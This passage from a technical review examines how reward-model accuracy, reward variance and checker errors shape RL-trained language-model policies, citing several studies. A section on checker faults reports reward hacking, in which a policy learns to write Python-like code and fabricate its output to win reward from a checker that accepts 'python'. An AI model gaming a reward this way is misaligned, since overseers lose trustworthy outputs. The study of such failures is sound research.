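In the answer-length example, the true score is a quadratic function of length. A mild penalty on complexity would select that quadratic from all the curves that fit the training answers perfectly, and the policy would write answers of the ideal length. A strong penalty would select the straight line, which drives the policy to write ever longer answers. The line is off by at most 0.07 points within the training data, so with ordinary noisy labels a developer could easily choose the wrong penalty and see no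 sign of it before training the policy.

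## Whether an objective that is harder to exploit trains a better policy

An objective that is hard to exploit can still train a policy poorly. In the extreme case, a judge that rejects every output can't be exploited, but it gives the policy no signal to learn from. A reward model can also rank every output correctly and still train a policy very slowly.

### Correct rankings with little separation

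Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this with reward variance, a measure of how far apart the scores are for outputs the policy is likely to write. For one prompt, it is

Var(r) = ½ · E[(r(y) − r(y′))²],

where y and y′ are two independent outputs from the policy. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so even a perfectly accurate reward model can have almost no reward variance.

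Suppose a policy writes answers A and B equally often, and A is better. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.50. Both rank the pair correctly. But basic reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards A in proportion to the difference in scores, so the policy learns 100 times more slowly from the second model.

The main theorem gives a minimum for the time t that the policy needs to raise its average score by a fixed amount:

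t ≥ C · (average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the average covers the training prompts at the start of training. C depends on the size of the increase, the KL penalty, the maximum output length and the policy's network. The bound applies to the true score as well as the proxy score. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The proof shows that low variance makes the gradient small and also keeps it from growing quickly.

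A second theorem covers a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every output. This policy can take arbitrarily long to improve with a perfectly accurate reward model, yet improve quickly with a reward model that ranks nearly every pair of outputs wrongly, if that model scores one good output far above the rest.

Razin and colleagues tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and a gold model that supplied the true scores. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and other models' outputs. They made a sixth reward model by compressing the true scores without changing their order. The table shows results for three of the five trained models, as well as for the compressed model and the true reward, with all scores on a common scale.

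| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on other models' outputs | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Compressed true scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed scores raised the true score much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, a learned reward model worked better than the true scores. With longer training, the true score levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell.

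After one pass, the gain in true score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The negative correlation is largely due to the compressed model, which the researchers built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. All the learned reward models started from the same policy, so their differences came from training data, not size.

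Accuracy still mattered when Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several policies. The least accurate one had the highest variance, and the scores it gave rose the most during training, but the true score did not rise accordingly. The best reward model also depended on the policy.

Rescaling can solve part of the problem. Algorithms that divide by the standard deviation of each group's rewards would treat scores of 0.51 and 0.50 like scores of 1 and 0, but the division also magnifies a real reward model's errors.

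### Slow learning can look like robustness

If a reward model barely changes the policy, the policy has little chance to exploit the reward model's errors. The reward model can therefore look robust when it is compared with others after a fixed number of training steps.

Comparing reward models after equal numbers of training steps can be misleading, as the reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues shows. Suppose two reward models have the same coefficients, a = 1 and b = 0.4, so their true scores follow the same curve and peak at a KL divergence of 20. After the same number of steps, one policy has reached a KL of 144 and a true score of 0.07, while the other has reached a KL of only 16 and a true score of 1.78. The second policy would suffer the same fall if training continued, so its higher score doesn't mean that its reward model is safer.

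Comparing policies at equal KL divergence avoids this mistake, as does training long enough to see each policy's true score peak. Neither check measures how much computation a slow reward model uses, which a developer also needs to know.

### The accuracy paradox

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. The policies were T5 models with about 60, 220 and 770 million parameters, trained to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. These reward models all had the same architecture, and the researchers varied their accuracy by training them for different numbers of steps.

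| Quality | Training steps | Accuracy of the reward models | Accuracy of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2–2,852 | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 2–1,256 | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 30–5,730 | 44–70% | 70.9% |

Ordinary overoptimization is an unlikely explanation because it should do the most harm under the least accurate reward models, and because the researchers stopped each run when its KL divergence passed a threshold. They suggest that very accurate reward models cause overfitting, but leave further study to future work.

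Reward variance could explain only some of the results. The reward model that trained the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate reward model for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality. Chen and colleagues also appear to have measured variation over a whole training run rather than among a policy's answers to one prompt.

The experimental setup may account for much of the paradox. The evaluators were wrong on 22% to 30% of their test examples, which made them hardly more accurate than the best reward models they were supposed to judge. The researchers also picked the best result from many combinations of reward model and training time. If ten reward models trained policies equally well and their results differed only by chance, a model other than the most accurate one would win nine times out of ten. The accuracy range may also be misleading,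 since a factuality model that scores 64% after two training steps has probably learned little more than which label is more common.

Later studies support the claim that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a better policy. They don't establish that moderate accuracy is best.

### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They used each model as the gold model with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the gain from optimizing the gold model remained when a policy optimized the proxy instead.

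The correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for reinforcement learning, so accuracy accounted for about 57% and 41% of the variation. For reinforcement learning, the most informative test pairs were those in which the better response was high-scoring, presumably because training moves the policy towards such responses. Some equally accurate reward models also differed in how far the gold score fell under best-of-n, which counts against the hypothesis that equal validation loss means equal robustness.

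*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found an even stronger relationship for best-of-n. Across 113 reward models, benchmark accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers the models picked from sets of 16. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, so reward variance doesn't affect it. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

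In 17 reinforcement learning runs, benchmark scores identified poor reward models but didn't distinguish decent ones from good ones. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good policies. But Malik and colleagues counted only the best policy checkpoint for each reward model, so one whose policy later collapsed could look as good as one whose policy stayed at its peak. Some high-scoring reward models trained poor policies because they came from a different fine-tuned version of the base model than the policy did, or had learned from different prompts than the policy.

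Accuracy was least predictive in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), which trained four policies against 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's gain in true score was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. Accuracy was more predictive in Wen and colleagues' experiments, possibly because their reward models differed mainly in label noise.

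Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, measured overoptimization directly for 14 reward models on mathematics. They fitted one curve, f, to the true score and another, g, to the proxy score as best-of-n optimization increased, and defined

γ = (area between f and g) / (area under f).

A γ of zero means that the curves coincide. γ accounted for more than 70% of the variation in how well policies did after reinforcement learning. It also predicted best-of-n results closely, but that is less surprising because the researchers used best-of-n to calculate it. Measuring γ for each reward model required more than 500,000 scored answers.

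Kim and colleagues then looked for a test that predicts γ but needs less computation. Comparing one human-written correct solution with one wrong solution from a language model, as RewardBench does, accounted for at most 3% of the variation in γ. The human solutions were much shorter, so a reward model could pass by preferring short answers. Comparing three correct and three wrong solutions from a variety of models accounted for 94% with one policy and 84% with another. The designs that best predicted γ accounted for 74% of the variation in reinforcement learning results, compared with 83% for the designs that best predicted those results, though with 14 reward models that difference may be due to chance.

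A judge's accuracy at marking answers right or wrong roughly indicates whether it will train a better policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with at most 81% accuracy left a policy worse than it started, while those with at least 92% improved it. Above that level, extra accuracy may add little. xVerify classified answers far more accurately than a common rule-based checker, but using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points.

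### Errors that speed up learning

Accuracy is a poor predictor partly because it counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues show that some errors have almost no effect and others help. In their simplified model, training pushes the policy toward an output with a strength equal to the output's probability multiplied by how far its score exceeds the policy's average. Training can therefore push the policy more strongly toward a common, mediocre output than toward a rare, excellent one.

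Suppose the best output scores 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre one scores 0.8 and has a probability of 20%, and everything else scores −1. The average score is −0.62. The push towards an output is its probability times how far its score is above the average, which gives 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best output and 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre one, about 18 times as strong. The policy settles on the mediocre output and may take a very long time to leave it. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre output −1, only the best output has a positive push, and the policy moves directly towards it.

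Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy to follow two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier, giving half credit for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for following both could teach it both. In other cases partial credit worked better, because the policy rarely earned the full reward. A stricter reward helps only if the policy already succeeds often enough to receive it sometimes.

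### The cost of rejecting correct answers

Strict checkers also withhold reward from correct answers. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers often make this mistake, even though they accept few wrong answers. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers to mathematical problems that one such checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct.

These false negatives matter most on hard problems. Suppose a policy solves a problem 10% of the time and gets eight attempts. With a perfect checker, there is a 43% chance that no attempt earns a reward and the policy learns nothing from them. If the checker rejects 40% of correct answers, the chance is 61%. Xu and colleagues saw a similar gap early in training, when the checker found no correct answer for 50% of prompts but the policy had actually failed on only 35%.

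The loss can grow as the policy improves. With the same checker, 4% of rejected answers are correct when the policy is right 10% of the time, but 88% are correct when it is right 95% of the time, so most of the penalties then fall on good answers.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the effect on learning speed for random errors. They use J, one minus the false-positive and false-negative rates. Late in training, the policy's error rate after time t, with learning rate η, is approximately

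4/(η²·J·t²) with no false negatives

√(FN(1 − FN))/(η·J·t) with false negatives.

The difference comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the checker accepts every correct answer, a nearly perfect policy gets almost identical rewards, so the division greatly amplifies the signal from its rare mistakes. False negatives, where the checker rejects a correct answer, prevent this by keeping the rewards varied.

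For example, two checkers could both have J = 0.8, one with 20% false positives and the other with 20% false negatives. By these formulas, with η = 1, the policy reaches a 1% error rate at about t = 22 with the first checker and t = 50 with the second. It reaches 0.01% at about t = 224 with the first and t = 5,000 with the second.

Rad and colleagues' programming experiments did not show this disadvantage. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. But these policies still failed most problems, so the late-training formulas hardly applied.

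Evidence from real checkers is mixed. Xu and colleagues found that the gap in useful prompts narrowed later in training, although by the end nearly half of the prompts had produced at least one wrongly rejected answer. Correcting the false negatives raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest. With such a verifier, a policy would lose more reward as it began to solve harder problems.

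*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong AI verifier mattered much more when training on problems whose answers were hard to check by rule. Developers often leave such problems out of training, but Xu and colleagues found that policies trained only on problems with easily checked answers did poorly on the rest.

### Accuracy and exploitability together

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding faults to an exact checker for decimal arithmetic. When the faulty checker rejected correct answers that used a common equation format, the policy stopped using the format and eventually did about as well as a policy trained with the exact checker. False negatives that the policy can avoid may therefore only delay learning.

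False positives in the checker did lasting damage to the policy. With the exact checker, the policy reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker also accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When it instead accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the policy learned to write Python-like code and make up the code's output.

A checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the correct answer led to a plateau, while one that accepted them on only one side led to collapse, even though it made fewer errors. The overall error rate therefore did not determine the outcome. When the checker accepts errors on both sides, the correct answer is still the safest target, but when it accepts them on only one side, a slightly wrong answer on that side is presumably safer.

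The table combines these results, Wang's experiments with weak AI judges, and the random-noise experiments that Gupta and Joshi collect. Accuracy here means accuracy before training.

| Objective model | Hard to exploit | Easy to exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Good final policy, but slow learning if scores are close together. Exact arithmetic checker: 85.6% | Plateau or collapse once the policy finds the exploit. Checker that accepts "python": 0.6% |
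| Inaccurate | Slower learning and sometimes a worse final policy. Rewards flipped on 40% of questions: 72.0%, against 75.9% without flips | Little or no improvement, and sometimes collapse. One-billion-parameter OLMo judge: 2% |

The percentages come from different tasks, so only the patterns are comparable. Policies also differ in how much random error they tolerate. The policy that reached 72.0% was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, while a Llama model with 8 billion collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped.
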